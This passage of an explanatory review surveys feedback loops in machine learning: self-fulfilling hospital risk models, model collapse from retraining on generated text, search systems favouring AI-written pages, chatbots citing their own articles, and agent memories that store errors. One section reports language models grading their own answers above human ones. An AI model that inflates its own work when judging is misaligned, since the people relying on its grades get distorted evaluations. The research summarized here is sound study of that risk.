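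Vaid and colleagues recommend that hospitals keep track of which patients a prediction has affected. In the example above, a record of who received the stronger treatment would let the model learn that the risk is 10 percent with it and 40 percent without it. But if everyone with these symptoms now gets the stronger treatment, the 40 percent figure can come only from earlier patients. The hospital no longer learns how current patients would do without the treatment, just as a bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

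### Warnings that come true

*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulates a loop in which a model's wrong predictions of death come true. If a model predicts that a patient will die, doctors who believe it may switch to palliative care, which relieves pain but does not try to cure. A patient who would have survived with treatment then dies, and the next model learns from this death as if it had been unavoidable. Missed warnings have no such effect in the simulation, because those patients die with or without treatment.

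The data cover 31,269 intensive care stays at Beth Israel Deaconess between 1996 and 2019, and about 10 percent of the patients died. The researchers trained models on the first two years and updated them year by year. They set each model's alarm threshold so that 20 percent of the patients who survived would get a false alarm. Out of 1,000 patients, 100 die and 900 survive, and 180 of the survivors get a false alarm. If doctors believe every alarm, the record shows 280 deaths instead of 100, and the model's false alarms account for most of them.

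A model updated on such data predicts death for more patients, which adds more false deaths to the data for the next update. When doctors always trusted the model, the false alarm rate grew with every update. The updated models also ended up less accurate than a model left unchanged since 1997. Without the loop, updating would have improved them.

How fast false alarms rose depended on how the hospital updated its model. They rose fastest when the update used only the newest batch of patients, and refitting the model on the past year alone was also among the worst methods. Using all the data, including the original records from before the model was introduced, slowed the rise most. That agrees with the theory, in which old independent data slow the change in the record. But earlier research on the same hospital had recommended refitting on the past year, because it helped models adapt after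 a change in the hospital's computer system. A hospital that doesn't know whether it has a feedback loop can't tell which advice to follow.

Adam and colleagues also varied how much the simulated doctors trusted the model. When doctors followed it in only 50 to 90 percent of cases and otherwise relied on their own judgement, false alarms rose more slowly. In another version, doctors trusted the model less as its false alarm rate went up. This worked for one type of model but not for another, whose false alarm rate looked acceptable on the old data the doctors used to judge it.

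The best remedy in these tests was to exclude from the new training data every patient the model had flagged. It did almost as well as removing exactly the false deaths, which a real hospital couldn't identify. The method resembles the correction by Ensign and colleagues, in which the police discard many of the crimes they find in heavily patrolled areas. Excluding flagged patients improved accuracy on this dataset even without a feedback loop, so some of the benefit may be unrelated to the loop. Adam and colleagues reject random decisions as a source of independent data because doctors would not trust a model that gave different advice for two similar patients.

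They describe their simulation as a worst case. It assumes that every patient with a false alarm dies if the doctors believe the alarm. In practice, some would recover anyway, and doctors would notice others improving and resume treatment.

Both studies used records from Beth Israel Deaconess, but their simulated loops run in opposite directions because the researchers made different assumptions about what doctors do after a warning. Doctors treat the patient more in Vaid's simulation and less in Adam's. The hospital's data cannot show which response is more common, so we can't tell from either study which way the loop would run on a real ward. Both responses occur in medicine. Doctors give cholesterol-lowering drugs to people with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, and they use survival scores in small cell lung cancer to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that seems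 futile.

### When a harmful model looks accurate

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, give these two examples and ask whether a hospital could detect the harm by checking a model's accuracy. They use a standard measure called AUC. For a model that predicts death, it is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen survivor, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once doctors use it.

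Their main example is radiotherapy for patients with terminal cancer. The treatment has side effects, so a hospital decides to offer it only to patients with a good chance of living another six months. Its model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so these patients no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients who benefited most.

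An invented example shows why the model then looks better. Suppose there are 100 patients with slow tumours and 100 with fast ones. With radiotherapy, 60 of those with slow tumours and 50 of those with fast tumours survive for six months. If the hospital stops giving radiotherapy to patients with fast tumours, only 30 of them survive that long. Twenty more patients die, yet the AUC rises from 0.55 to 0.65, because tumour type now separates survivors from non-survivors more clearly.

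Conversely, a useful model can lose accuracy because people act on its predictions. Suppose 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would die untreated. Doctors use a model to identify the high-risk patients, and a new treatment reduces deaths in that group to 10. The treatment has saved 30 lives, but the model's AUC has fallen from 0.70 to 0.50, so a hospital that judged the model by accuracy would withdraw it.

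Whether a change in AUC is good or bad news therefore depends on who received treatment before and who receives it now. van Amsterdam and colleagues work out every combination for a simple case with two groups of patients, in which doctors previously treated either everyone or no one:

| Treatment before the model | Treatment with the model | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one | High-risk patients | Harmful | Beneficial |
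| Everyone | High-risk patients only | Beneficial | Harmful |
| No one | Low-risk patients | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Everyone | Low-risk patients only | Harmful | Beneficial |

They also calculated outcomes for a range of treatment effects and found that harmful self-fulfilling models do not require extreme values. In some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1. These results come from proofs and calculations rather than hospital records, and real doctors rarely treat everyone or no one. The results show that good accuracy after deployment doesn't rule out harm, but they don't show how often harmful models are in use.

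Adam and colleagues found a related weakness in their simulation, where the AUC of one type of model stayed almost constant while its false alarms multiplied. AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so if predicted risk rises for every patient but the ranking doesn't change, AUC stays the same while more patients cross the alarm threshold.

Another common check is calibration: whether 30 percent of the patients with a predicted risk of 30 percent actually have the outcome. This would expose the rising false alarms, but a useless model can also pass. If a model was well calibrated on the old data and remains so after doctors start using it, patients with the same predicted risk are doing exactly as well as before. In the setting that van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse, such a model has changed nobody's outcome and was useless for choosing treatments. A clinical trial comparing patients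 treated with and without the model's advice would avoid both problems, because it measures how many patients survive rather than how well the model predicted survival.

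## Experiments that retrain models on their own outputs

The simulations of shops, police and hospitals depend on assumptions about how people respond to advice, but retraining experiments leave those responses out. A model labels pictures or writes text, and researchers add its outputs to the training data and train the next model on the combined data.

### Dogs, cooks and quotation marks

After proving their limit on drift, Taori and Hashimoto tested it in three experiments. In each experiment, they added 5,000 examples to the training data per round and kept all the earlier examples. In the two image experiments, they compared having the latest model supply 80 percent of the new labels with having it supply half.

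In the first task, a small image classifier had to recognize small pictures of animals and vehicles. Half of the pictures showed dogs. Taori and Hashimoto started with 50,000 labelled pictures and retrained the classifier for 90 rounds. In the 80 percent version, the model's own labels made up 72 percent of the final record, yet the share of pictures it called dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points, compared with 0.3 points in the other version. Taori and Hashimoto attribute these small increases to the classifier's sampler-like behaviour, but it was also right about most pictures, which left few errors to amplify. Its accuracy improved by 1.6 to 2.4 percent as the record grew, so a developer who watched only accuracy would have missed the small rise in bias.

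The second experiment used photographs of activities such as cooking. The model had to name the activity and the people and objects involved, including whether a person was female or male. For activities in which people had labelled about 70 percent of the photographs female, the first model already labelled 90 percent female. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97 percent when the model supplied most of the new labels and 95 percent when it supplied half. For activities that were initially mostly male, the share of female labels fell below 10 percent.

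The theorem gives no useful limit here, because multiplying the first model's 20-point error by 2 or by 5 takes the share past 100 percent. But the loop added only five to seven points. The other 20 came from the first training, before any output had returned as data. Someone who compared only the human labels with the last model would attribute the whole difference to the loop.

In the third experiment, GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, completed sentences from a collection that includes toxic text. The record started with 20,000 human sentences, and in each of 13 rounds the model wrote 80 percent of the sentences added. Taori and Hashimoto compared two ways of generating text. Beam search keeps the ten most likely partial sentences at each step and outputs the most likely one at the end, so it is close to top-answer output. Nucleus sampling draws each word at random from the most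 likely words that together account for 90 percent of the probability, so it is close to sampled output.

About 23 percent of the human-written sentences were toxic, compared with 14.5 percent of the first model's. After retraining, the rate stayed at 14.5 percent with nucleus sampling and fell to 11.5 percent with beam search, which widened the model's existing gap from the human text. Repetition changed much more than toxicity. Taori and Hashimoto measured it by counting quotation marks, because the repetitive outputs were full of them.

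| Method | Quotation marks per output, first model | After 13 rounds | Five-word sequences copied from the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus sampling | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2% |
| Beam search | 2.5 | 5.7 | 11% |
| Beam search with an overfitted model | about 0.6 | 0.8 | 25% |

With ordinary beam search, repetition even exceeded the theorem's limit, which assumes that the model's error doesn't grow.

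The last row of the table shows deliberate overfitting, the remedy Taori and Hashimoto tried. They made five times as many passes over the training data so that the model would nearly memorize it and reproduce its proportions even with beam search. This almost stopped the growth in quotation marks but made the model much worse at predicting new text. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words it chooses between at each step, rose from 32 to 599. They leave open whether such a model could be useful. Nucleus sampling looks like the better remedy, since it produced fewer quotation marks and copied far less.

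### Replacing the original data or keeping it

In their 2024 experiments, Shumailov and colleagues replaced all the training data in every round, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept the original data and avoided collapse. Shumailov's group used OPT-125M, a small language model. According to *Bias Amplification* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), most of the model's text became more predictable, but the distribution of perplexities also developed a longer tail.

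Later work has mostly moved away from replacing all real data with model outputs. *The Anti-Ouroboros Effect* (Adapala, 2025) cites a warning by Schaeffer and colleagues that researchers use conflicting definitions of model collapse and that the most catastrophic predictions often assume developers delete all their real data.

Vu and colleagues tested both approaches on newer models, in experiments with two models that learn from each other. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on science questions and another on school mathematics, and gave both copies passages from the same books. Each later generation trained on 12,500 examples, which were either all original, all outputs of the two models, or an equal mix. The experiments ran for 15 generations with OPT-350m and the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, and for eight with the 3-billion-parameter version.

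Models trained only on their own outputs got worse at their subjects. The smaller Llama's loss on mathematics, which is the natural logarithm of its perplexity, rose from 1.2 to 1.9, so its perplexity doubled from about 3.3 to 6.7. When half the data were original, the loss rose only to 1.3. The science model did as well with half original data as with only original data. These results support Gerstgrasser's side of the argument, although 15 generations can't show what would happen after hundreds.

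The models also learned from each other. When half the training data was original, the science model's loss on mathematics fell from 2.0 to 1.4, but it rose to 2.5 when the models did not exchange texts. Each model generated its texts by completing prompts from its own dataset, so the texts gave the other model some of that dataset's subject matter.

At the same time, the two models' answers became more alike. Vu and colleagues measured this by converting the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and calculating the cosine similarity between the lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

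| Prompts from | Similarity at the start | After 15 generations without exchange | After 15 generations with half generated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Mathematics | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Books | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.64 |

Similarity for books rose by 0.14 in the loop, but the middle column shows that 0.09 of that rise occurred without any exchange, because both models kept training on the same books. The exchange clearly increased similarity for science and mathematics. Some of that increase may be harmless, since two models that both learn to answer a science question correctly will give similar answers.

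### Political slant over ten rounds

Wang and colleagues tested whether retraining can make a model more politically biased. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518 American news articles, a third each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model then wrote its own version of every article, and they trained the next model on these versions alone. They repeated this for ten rounds and measured the slant of the results with a separate classifier.

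Before any fine-tuning, the classifier rated 46.8 percent of GPT-2's articles right-leaning and only about 5 percent left-leaning. After training on the balanced human articles, the right-leaning share was 53.7 percent. It rose about 14 points during synthetic training, reaching 67.6 percent by the sixth round, and then levelled off. As with the photographs of cooks, much of the bias was there before the synthetic training began.

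The model wrote each article in blocks of 64 tokens (words or parts of words), each prompted with the human article's title or a passage from the article. The slant grew even though human text steered the topics in every round. The researchers used deterministic generation, which gives the same output for the same prompt, to make the experiment easier to reproduce. Taori and Hashimoto's results suggest that such methods amplify bias more than sampling does, so a run with sampled output would be a useful comparison.

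The classifier is another source of uncertainty. It performed well on human-written articles, scoring 0.92 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. But later models wrote increasingly repetitive text, which the classifier had not learned to judge. If the classifier tends to label such text right-leaning, part of the trend could be measurement error.

Wang and colleagues tried three remedies: overfitting, keeping some of the original articles in each round's data, and accumulating data over the rounds. In the October 2024 version of their paper, they report that both keeping original articles and accumulating data worked against bias and collapse. They qualify this in the later version, where keeping original articles worked when the articles were balanced but not when they had started with only centrist ones. In that case the model became more centrist, as one would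 expect, since the retained articles were all centrist.

Wang and colleagues also claim that bias and collapse have different causes inside the model, because changes in the two correlate with largely different neurons. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because two sets of neurons picked by chance would also overlap little. The researchers tested 9,216 neurons at a 5 percent significance threshold, so about 460 would pass each test by chance, and two random sets of that size would share only about 23.

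### AI-written medical notes

In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 on 216,307 chest X-ray reports, had it write the same number of new reports, and trained a fresh copy of GPT-2 on those. They continued to a fourth generation without adding any real reports. The number of different words in the reports fell from 12,078 to about 200. In the sample the researchers examined, masses, nodules and fractures no longer appeared, while common diagnoses such as pneumonia still did.

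The text generation settings probably explain much of this loss. GPT-2 wrote the reports at a temperature of 0.7, which means raising each word's probability to the power 1/0.7 and then rescaling, so likely words become even more likely. Suppose that 1 report in 100 mentions a finding, and that whether a report mentions it depends on a single word choice. Even if every model perfectly learned how often its training reports mentioned the finding, it would appear in about 1 report in 710 after one round and 1 in 200 million after four. Sampling from the unmodified probabilities would have kept it at 1 in 100 on average.

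A test with larger datasets supports this explanation. If rare words disappeared by chance, more data would slow the loss. He and colleagues increased the number of synthetic reports from 5,000 to 25,000 over four generations, and the last model still used just 84 different words, compared with 62 when the number stayed at 5,000. Its perplexity on real reports was also higher, at 347 instead of 212. They conclude that the extra synthetic data accelerated the damage, but the 212 has a margin of plus or minus 209, so the data show only that the extra reports didn't help much.

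The first model's perplexity on real reports was about 5.4. After four generations, perplexity rose to 212 with no real data, but only to 8.2 when a quarter of each generation's data was real, 6.8 with half and 6.2 with three-quarters. He and colleagues recommend at least 50 to 75 percent real data, but on this measure a quarter was enough to prevent almost all of the damage. With a quarter, the model could still predict real reports fairly well, but its own reports used only 43 different words and no longer resembled real ones.

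The researchers also trained a system that writes reports from chest X-rays. Every generation trained on the same 9,781 real images, but from the second generation on, the previous model wrote the accompanying reports. The share of unique reports fell from 96 percent before the loop to less than 1 percent after four rounds. The rate of false reassurance, meaning reports of no acute findings when the image showed serious disease, rose from 13 to 40 percent. The system collapsed despite the real images because it learned what to write about them from AI-written reports.

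Some of the figures conflict. Detection of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) falls from 82 to 30 percent in one analysis and rises from 34 to 95 percent in another. He and colleagues interpret the rise as hallucination. However, 95 percent is also the share of reports that called the X-ray normal, so the count may have included the stock phrase "no pneumothorax". The paper also gives the fall in an overall safety score as 55 percent in one place and 70 percent in another. The narrowing is too large for these discrepancies to explain, but they make the exact percentages less reliable.

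Another experiment generated the X-ray images themselves. The share that appeared to show men rose from 53 to 70 percent over four generations of purely synthetic training. The share stayed at 53 percent when half the training data were real.

### Why tests from inside the loop miss the damage

A developer who tests a model on recent records may be testing it on the outputs of earlier models. Suppose that 40 of 100 patients have abnormal X-rays, but the AI-written reports on file identify only five of these and call the other 95 X-rays normal. A new model that calls every X-ray normal agrees with 95 percent of the reports. A perfect model agrees with only 65 percent, because it disagrees with the reports on the 35 abnormal X-rays they missed. A hospital that chose between the two models by comparing them with its own files would choose the one that misses all 40 abnormal X-rays.

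The experiments by He and colleagues show a similar problem. After four generations without real data, GPT-2 was almost certain of every next word in its own reports (perplexity 1.08) but predicted real reports poorly (perplexity 212). A test on AI-written reports alone would have made it seem excellent.

The paper calls the ratio between these two figures a confidence gap, but perplexity on real text is a better warning sign of damage. The ratio is a poor measure because any model predicts its own text fairly well, particularly at a low temperature. With 75 percent real data, the gap was still fivefold (fourfold in another passage), although the model predicted real reports nearly as well as at the start.

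Measures that need no reference text can mislead as well. The next table shows results from a smaller experiment with 790 clinical notes.

| Measure | Real notes | After one synthetic round | After four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different words as a share of all words | 4.2% | 7.0% | 2.0% |
| Medical terms as a share of all words | 2.4% | 2.6% | 1.5% |
| Number of different medical terms | 656 | 464 | 222 |
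| Perplexity on real notes | 17 | 81 | 787 |

After one round of retraining, the generated text looked more varied and slightly more medical than real notes, but almost a third of the medical terms had already disappeared. The measures of variety and medical content showed a problem only later.

An experiment with 1,000 notes on glaucoma patients used Qwen3-8B, a model about 65 times the size of the GPT-2 used for the other notes. The vocabulary never shrank, and the number of different words rose from 11,195 to 37,456. Much of the new vocabulary had nothing to do with medicine, and terms that distinguish the types of glaucoma became 78.5 percent rarer. The experiment used a repetition penalty, which makes a model less likely to reuse words and may have pushed it towards irrelevant ones.

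People can judge the text without relying on the record. In a study by He and colleagues, two doctors edited 100 AI-written discharge summaries until they were fit for use. The doctors had to change 57 percent of the content from a model trained on real summaries, 65 percent after one round of training on synthetic summaries, and about 88 percent after two or three rounds. The model was therefore not very useful even before it was retrained on its own output, but the doctors' edits still showed a decline.

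Hospitals need notes written without AI for testing models as well as for training them. A hospital can set aside notes from before it introduced AI and use them only for testing. As treatments change, these notes will become less representative, so doctors would occasionally have to write new ones without it.

### Filtering the outputs

Developers can also check the outputs before training on them. Adapala tested this with Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, which summarized scientific papers for five generations. In one version, each generation trained on all 100 of its own summaries. In another, a quality filter kept only summaries that scored at least 0.15 on ROUGE-L, which measures the overlap in wording with a reference summary, normally the paper's own abstract. In a third, the researcher discarded the same number of summaries at random.

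On 50 papers set aside for testing, the average ROUGE-L score fell from 0.1746 to 0.1684 without a filter and to 0.1672 with random selection. With the quality filter it ended where it started, at 0.1746, so on this measure the filter prevented a decline but did not improve on the original model. Adapala reports a 6.6 percent improvement, but measures it from the score of 0.1638 after the first generation. Two other automatic measures improved slightly.

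Adapala writes that the filter had a small probability of accepting a summary below the threshold, and gives this probability as 1 minus the recent average score. With average scores near 0.17, this would be about 83 percent. Either the formula is wrong or the filter worked despite accepting most of the summaries below the threshold.

Even with a filter that works well, the loop still depends partly on people. If the filter compares each summary with a human-written abstract, human judgement influences the training data in every round, even though no human-written sentences are added. Adapala also cites Feng and colleagues, who found that imperfect checks can prevent collapse. This is plausible because recognizing a good summary is often easier than writing one.

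Adapala's experiment did not measure whether the summaries became more alike. A quality filter could keep scores steady while removing unusual but good answers, much as users who publish only their favourite pictures drive out other styles. Adapala acknowledges the risk of a "preference monoculture" if the filter represents too narrow a set of values.

He and colleagues designed their filter to encourage variety. It kept the synthetic reports that most resembled real ones and favoured unusual real reports. When a quarter of the training data was real, the filter increased the number of different words in the model's reports from 43 to 93, still a tiny fraction of the original vocabulary. Perplexity on real reports barely changed, from 8.2 to 8.1. The filter worked better for X-ray images, where it improved quality by 40 percent and made training on a quarter real data almost as effective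 as training on half.

Human checking is expensive, so developers often let a language model do it. In *Model Autophagy Analysis to Explicate Self-consumption within Human-AI Interactions*, Yang, Ali and colleagues (2024) asked six models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to grade answers written by people and by one another. The models tended to overrate their own answers and underrate human ones. Some gave high marks to answers deliberately made worse with ChatGPT, which people spotted easily. A filter with this bias would remove human text from the record first, which would also remove the independent data that limit drift. These models are several generations old, so a developer would need to test whether current ones share the bias.

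### How commercial training differs

Companies don't train new models only on the last model's outputs. Vu and colleagues describe training on a very large collection of text, then fine-tuning for particular behaviour, then later updates. Llama 3's fine-tuning included many rounds of human feedback. Meta lists licensed data and information from its own products among the sources for Llama 4, and Microsoft used filtered web pages for Phi-2. Continued access to human text and judgement should make a collapse like GPT-2's on X-ray reports much less likely.

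Developers add some AI text to training data on purpose. Microsoft trained its Phi models partly on synthetic "textbook" material and used more synthetic data to fill gaps in their mathematical ability. Developers can choose the topics and check the answers, so this material may add knowledge that web pages lack. Experiments that feed a model's unchecked output straight back to it provide little evidence about this use.

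Other commercial practices could make models more alike. GPT, Llama and PaLM all trained on Wikipedia and collections of books, and many developers use the same archive of web pages, Common Crawl. A new crawl contains text from several companies' models, so each company may train on its competitors' outputs as well as its own. Vu and colleagues imitate this situation, but unlike a real crawl, their experiments add no new human text after the start.

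The share of AI text also affects the results. Visokay and colleagues estimated this share at 24 percent for the web. In the medical experiment closest to that mix, three-quarters of the data was real, and perplexity on real reports rose by about 15 percent over four generations. The comparison is loose, because a small model wrote all the synthetic reports from the same opening words, while people prompt chatbots with millions of different questions. Since 2023, technical reports on new models have generally left out what was in the training data, so outsiders can't tell which experimental mix is closest to commercial practice.

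## Experiments where stored answers are looked up again

Stored answers can return even when nobody retrains the model, because many chatbots search the web before answering and give the model the pages they find along with the question. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps, often keep a memory of past tasks and look up similar ones in much the same way.

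Suppose someone asks a chatbot which houseplants survive in a dark room. The chatbot reads ten pages, only one of which recommends the cast-iron plant, and leaves that plant out of its answer. The user turns the answer into a blog post. When somebody else asks the same question, the search finds the post instead of the page that recommended the cast-iron plant. None of the pages the chatbot reads now mentions that plant, even though the model hasn't changed. The same thing can happen without a blog post when an agent has a memory, because the agent saves the answer itself.

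This kind of feedback can be much faster than feedback through retraining, and is easier to undo. If the blogger deletes the post, the old page returns to the top ten and the model gets the same texts as before. But each answer draws on only a few texts, so a single recycled answer can affect it far more than it would as one of millions of training documents.

### Do search systems prefer AI text?

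Whether a search favors AI text depends on the search system. BM25, an older method, scores pages by the words they share with the question. Neural search systems compare the meanings of questions and pages. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) credits Dai and colleagues with discovering that common neural systems rank AI text above human text, a preference they named source bias.

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spiral of Silence*, took 200 questions from each of four question sets and added five AI-written texts per question to a collection of human writing. The AI texts filled between 20 and 58 percent of the top five places with the search system BM25, depending on the question set, and between 81 and 86 percent with a neural system called BGE. These figures don't prove bias, because the models had written each text for the specific question. A search system that ranked only by relevance might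 also have put them first, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

A fairer test compares human and AI versions of the same passage. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) runs this test on 13 neural retrieval systems and 14 datasets, using AI versions meant to keep the meaning of the human ones. It links the preference for AI text to a common training method, in which developers show the system questions paired with relevant passages.

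Whether a search system favours AI text also depends on its training examples. According to *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026), training on MS MARCO, a popular collection of search questions, consistently made systems favour AI text. Training on another collection, NQ320K, moved them towards human text, and a third had no consistent effect. The same experiments cast doubt on the explanation in *Perplexity Trap* that search systems overrate text that is predictable to a language model. If source bias comes from training, developers may be able to remove it. But training on AI-written text strengthened it, so a search system trained on a web full of AI text could favour that text more.

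### Steady accuracy, fewer human sources

Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), from the search company NAVER, examined what happens as AI text accumulates in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*. They collected ten web pages for each of 1,000 questions, then added 20 AI-written articles per question, one at a time. A small model, GPT-5-nano, wrote the articles by merging some of the original pages, as a content farm might. The researchers ranked the texts with either BM25 or a language model.

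| AI share of the collection | AI share of the top ten (BM25) | AI share of the top ten (language model) | Correct answers (BM25) | Correct answers (language model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% | 68.4% |
| 33% | 43% | 45% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| 50% | 68% | 76% | 69.1% | 70.9% |
| 67% | 81% | 80% | 67.7% | 70.2% |

AI articles were overrepresented in the top ten, but accuracy hardly changed. Their higher ranking may have been partly justified, since 67 percent of them were factually correct, compared with 52 percent of the original pages. Results were worse when the researchers added articles with deliberately altered facts. These articles also made up 67 percent of the collection, and they took 19 percent of the top ten places with BM25 and almost none with the language model. Accuracy with BM25 fell to 65.6 percent.

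Yu and colleagues describe the first result as a collapse in source diversity, but they counted AI texts and did not measure how similar the texts were. Their experiment also has no feedback loop, because every merged article drew on the original pages and never on an earlier AI article.

Chen and colleagues simulated a loop. After adding the first AI texts, they had five language models answer the questions using the search results, added the answers to the collection and repeated the process, for ten rounds in total. By the end, human text made up less than 10 percent of the top 50 search results. Some of this decline was hard to avoid, because if every round added five texts per question, as the first one did, there were 50 by the end, enough to fill the whole list. The top five results also became more similar to each other, though this similarity eventually levelled off.

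Between the first round and the last, the share of questions with a correct answer in the top five search results also fell by about a fifth on two of the question sets. The models still answered as accurately as before.

Suppose, for example, that a chatbot is asked the same 100 questions every day and has a 70 percent chance of answering each one correctly. It gets about 70 right each day, but not always the same 70, so someone who asks again may get a better answer. If the chatbot instead keeps finding and copying its first answers, its accuracy is still about 70 percent, but it gets the same questions wrong every day. Chen and colleagues saw a similar split. By the tenth round, the top results almost always contained the right answer when the models answered correctly, and almost never when they answered wrongly. Fewer than 1 percent of questions still switched between right and wrong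 from one round to the next.

Average accuracy therefore can't reveal this loop. A developer would have to check whether wrong answers stay wrong, and whether the search results for those questions still include correct pages. The simulation may exaggerate the problem, because nobody in it publishes a correction. Its language models, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, are also several generations old.

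### Chatbots that cite their own articles

The most direct experiments on self-citation come from Graphite, a marketing firm with a commercial interest in how chatbots choose their sources. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) ask GPT-5.2 ten times who the best streamers on the video platform Twitch are, giving it the same web pages each time. Kai Cenat appears in all ten answers, xQc in five and Squeezie in two. They then have the model expand one of its answers into an article, replace one of the original pages with it and ask again. After five rounds, all ten answers name the same streamers, including xQc but not Ninja, whom the model had often named at first. In nine runs of the experiment, different streamers remained each time, so who stayed depended largely on chance.

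The firm ran 1,528 such simulations, and 79.6 percent ended in what it calls collapse. For questions that compare products, people or places, this means that all ten answers name the same ones. For general advice, it means that a language model judges every sampled pair of answers to be paraphrases. Graphite's *AI Search Collapse* reports these results for one version of GPT-5.2:

| How the model's own articles enter | Comparison questions: collapsed before and after | Advice questions: collapsed before and after |
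|---|---|---|
| They replace all pages every round | 3% → 88% | 30% → 91% |
| They replace one page per round | 3% → 88% | 21% → 95% |
| They join a pool that the model searches | 2% → 77% | 32% → 75% |

Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also collapsed in most runs. When the researchers added no self-written articles, the answers varied only as much as expected from random sampling.

Chance alone would probably have reduced the variety more slowly. If each new page copied one of the previous ten at random, about 35 percent of the variety would remain after ten rounds. But the chatbot reads all ten pages and may favour names that several of them share, which would speed up the loss.

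When one of the model's own articles competed with the original pages, the model cited it 39 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for other AI-written pages and 7 percent for human-written ones. Among pages that GPT-5.2 had given top marks for relevance, organization and directness, the model cited its own articles 38 percent of the time and the originals 13 percent.

Graphite suggests that models prefer their own work, but the model may instead favour its articles because they are convenient summaries. It wrote each article from an answer to the same question, based on the same pages, so the article already combines much of what the other pages contain. A person or another model might have written an equally convenient summary. The researchers didn't test this, and they say they can't tell whether the model favours the article's content or its style.

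The simulations also make self-citation much easier than it is on the web. Even in the version with a search, the pool starts with the pages for a single question and gains only the model's own articles. Druck and Smith acknowledge that people would keep publishing other material. An article on the web would also have to outrank competing pages before the chatbot read it.

Real chatbots cite AI-written pages. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026), an independent study from Northwestern University, put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four chatbots. A detection program classified about 16 percent of the cited pages it could check as AI-generated. The share was 7 percent for ChatGPT, 9 percent for Perplexity, 15 percent for Gemini and 28 percent for Copilot. In tests, the program flagged none of 200 human-written texts, but it missed 31 percent of articles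 from websites that journalists had identified as AI-generated. If it missed the same proportion of the AI-generated pages that the chatbots cited, the true share would be about 23 percent.

Graphite reports a much higher share for ChatGPT, 39 percent in January 2026 and 43 percent in June. Its questions were mostly product comparisons and similar requests, which may attract more mass-produced articles. It also counted pages that its detector labelled as a mix of human and AI writing. Neither study identifies which model wrote a page, so neither shows how often a chatbot cites its own writing. Labels wouldn't help much, since Allaham and Diakopoulos checked 200 pages that a detector had flagged and found none that disclosed the use of AI.

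### Agents that remember their mistakes

An agent with a memory saves its own work, so there is no doubt about who wrote the stored answers. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini. One writes code to answer questions about hospital records, one plans a car's path and one identifies attacks on computer networks. Before each task, the agent looks up one to four similar past tasks and reads how it handled them.

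Xiong and colleagues found that the more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output, which they call experience-following. The correlation they report doesn't measure how often an agent repeats an old answer outright. Close matches become easier to find as the memory grows, so an agent that stores its work will tend to follow its past outputs more over time.

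Whether this helps depends on what the agent stores. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed successfully under four rules.

| What enters the memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the initial examples | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Everything | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Results that a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Results that pass a check against the known answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

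Storing everything was worse than storing nothing, though only slightly for network attacks. The strict check in the last row stands in for a person reviewing each result. Like independent data, the check brings in information from outside the loop, but many real tasks have no answer key to check against.

To trace the errors, the researchers ran a second version of the driving experiment in which the agent looked up the same past tasks but saw the correct path instead of the one it had stored. The agent that stored everything and the one that relied on a language model's approval both fell further and further behind this error-free version. The agent with the strict check caught up and eventually did slightly better. The two versions differ only in whether the looked-up examples contain the agent's own output, so the comparison is unusually direct evidence of a feedback loop.

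Deleting entries can help too. One rule removes entries that the agent has rarely looked up. With the strict check, it cut the hospital agent's memory from 1,012 entries to 302 without lowering accuracy. A second rule removes entries that the agent has used several times with poor results. It raised accuracy from 38.9 to 42.7 percent for hospital records and from 63.3 to 67.7 percent for network attacks. Some of the deleted entries looked relevant but had been poor guides to the new task. Using both rules left the hospital agent with 248 entries and an accuracy of 42.9 percent.

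However, deletion works well only if the judge is accurate, because a flawed judge both lets bad entries in and deletes good ones. When a language model decided which results were poor, the second rule reduced accuracy on network attacks from 60.7 to 53.1 percent.

Xiong and colleagues measured success rather than variety. That makes sense for these tasks, since a driving agent should repeat a good path. Variety would matter more for an agent that suggests gifts or research topics.

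### Pictures and captions without people

Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, tested creative work in a loop with almost no memory. An image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, drew a picture from a text. A second model, LLaVA, described the picture in at most 50 words, and the generator drew the next picture from that description alone. The researchers ran 700 chains for 100 rounds each, using 100 varied opening texts and seven settings for how randomly LLaVA chose its words. They didn't retrain either model.

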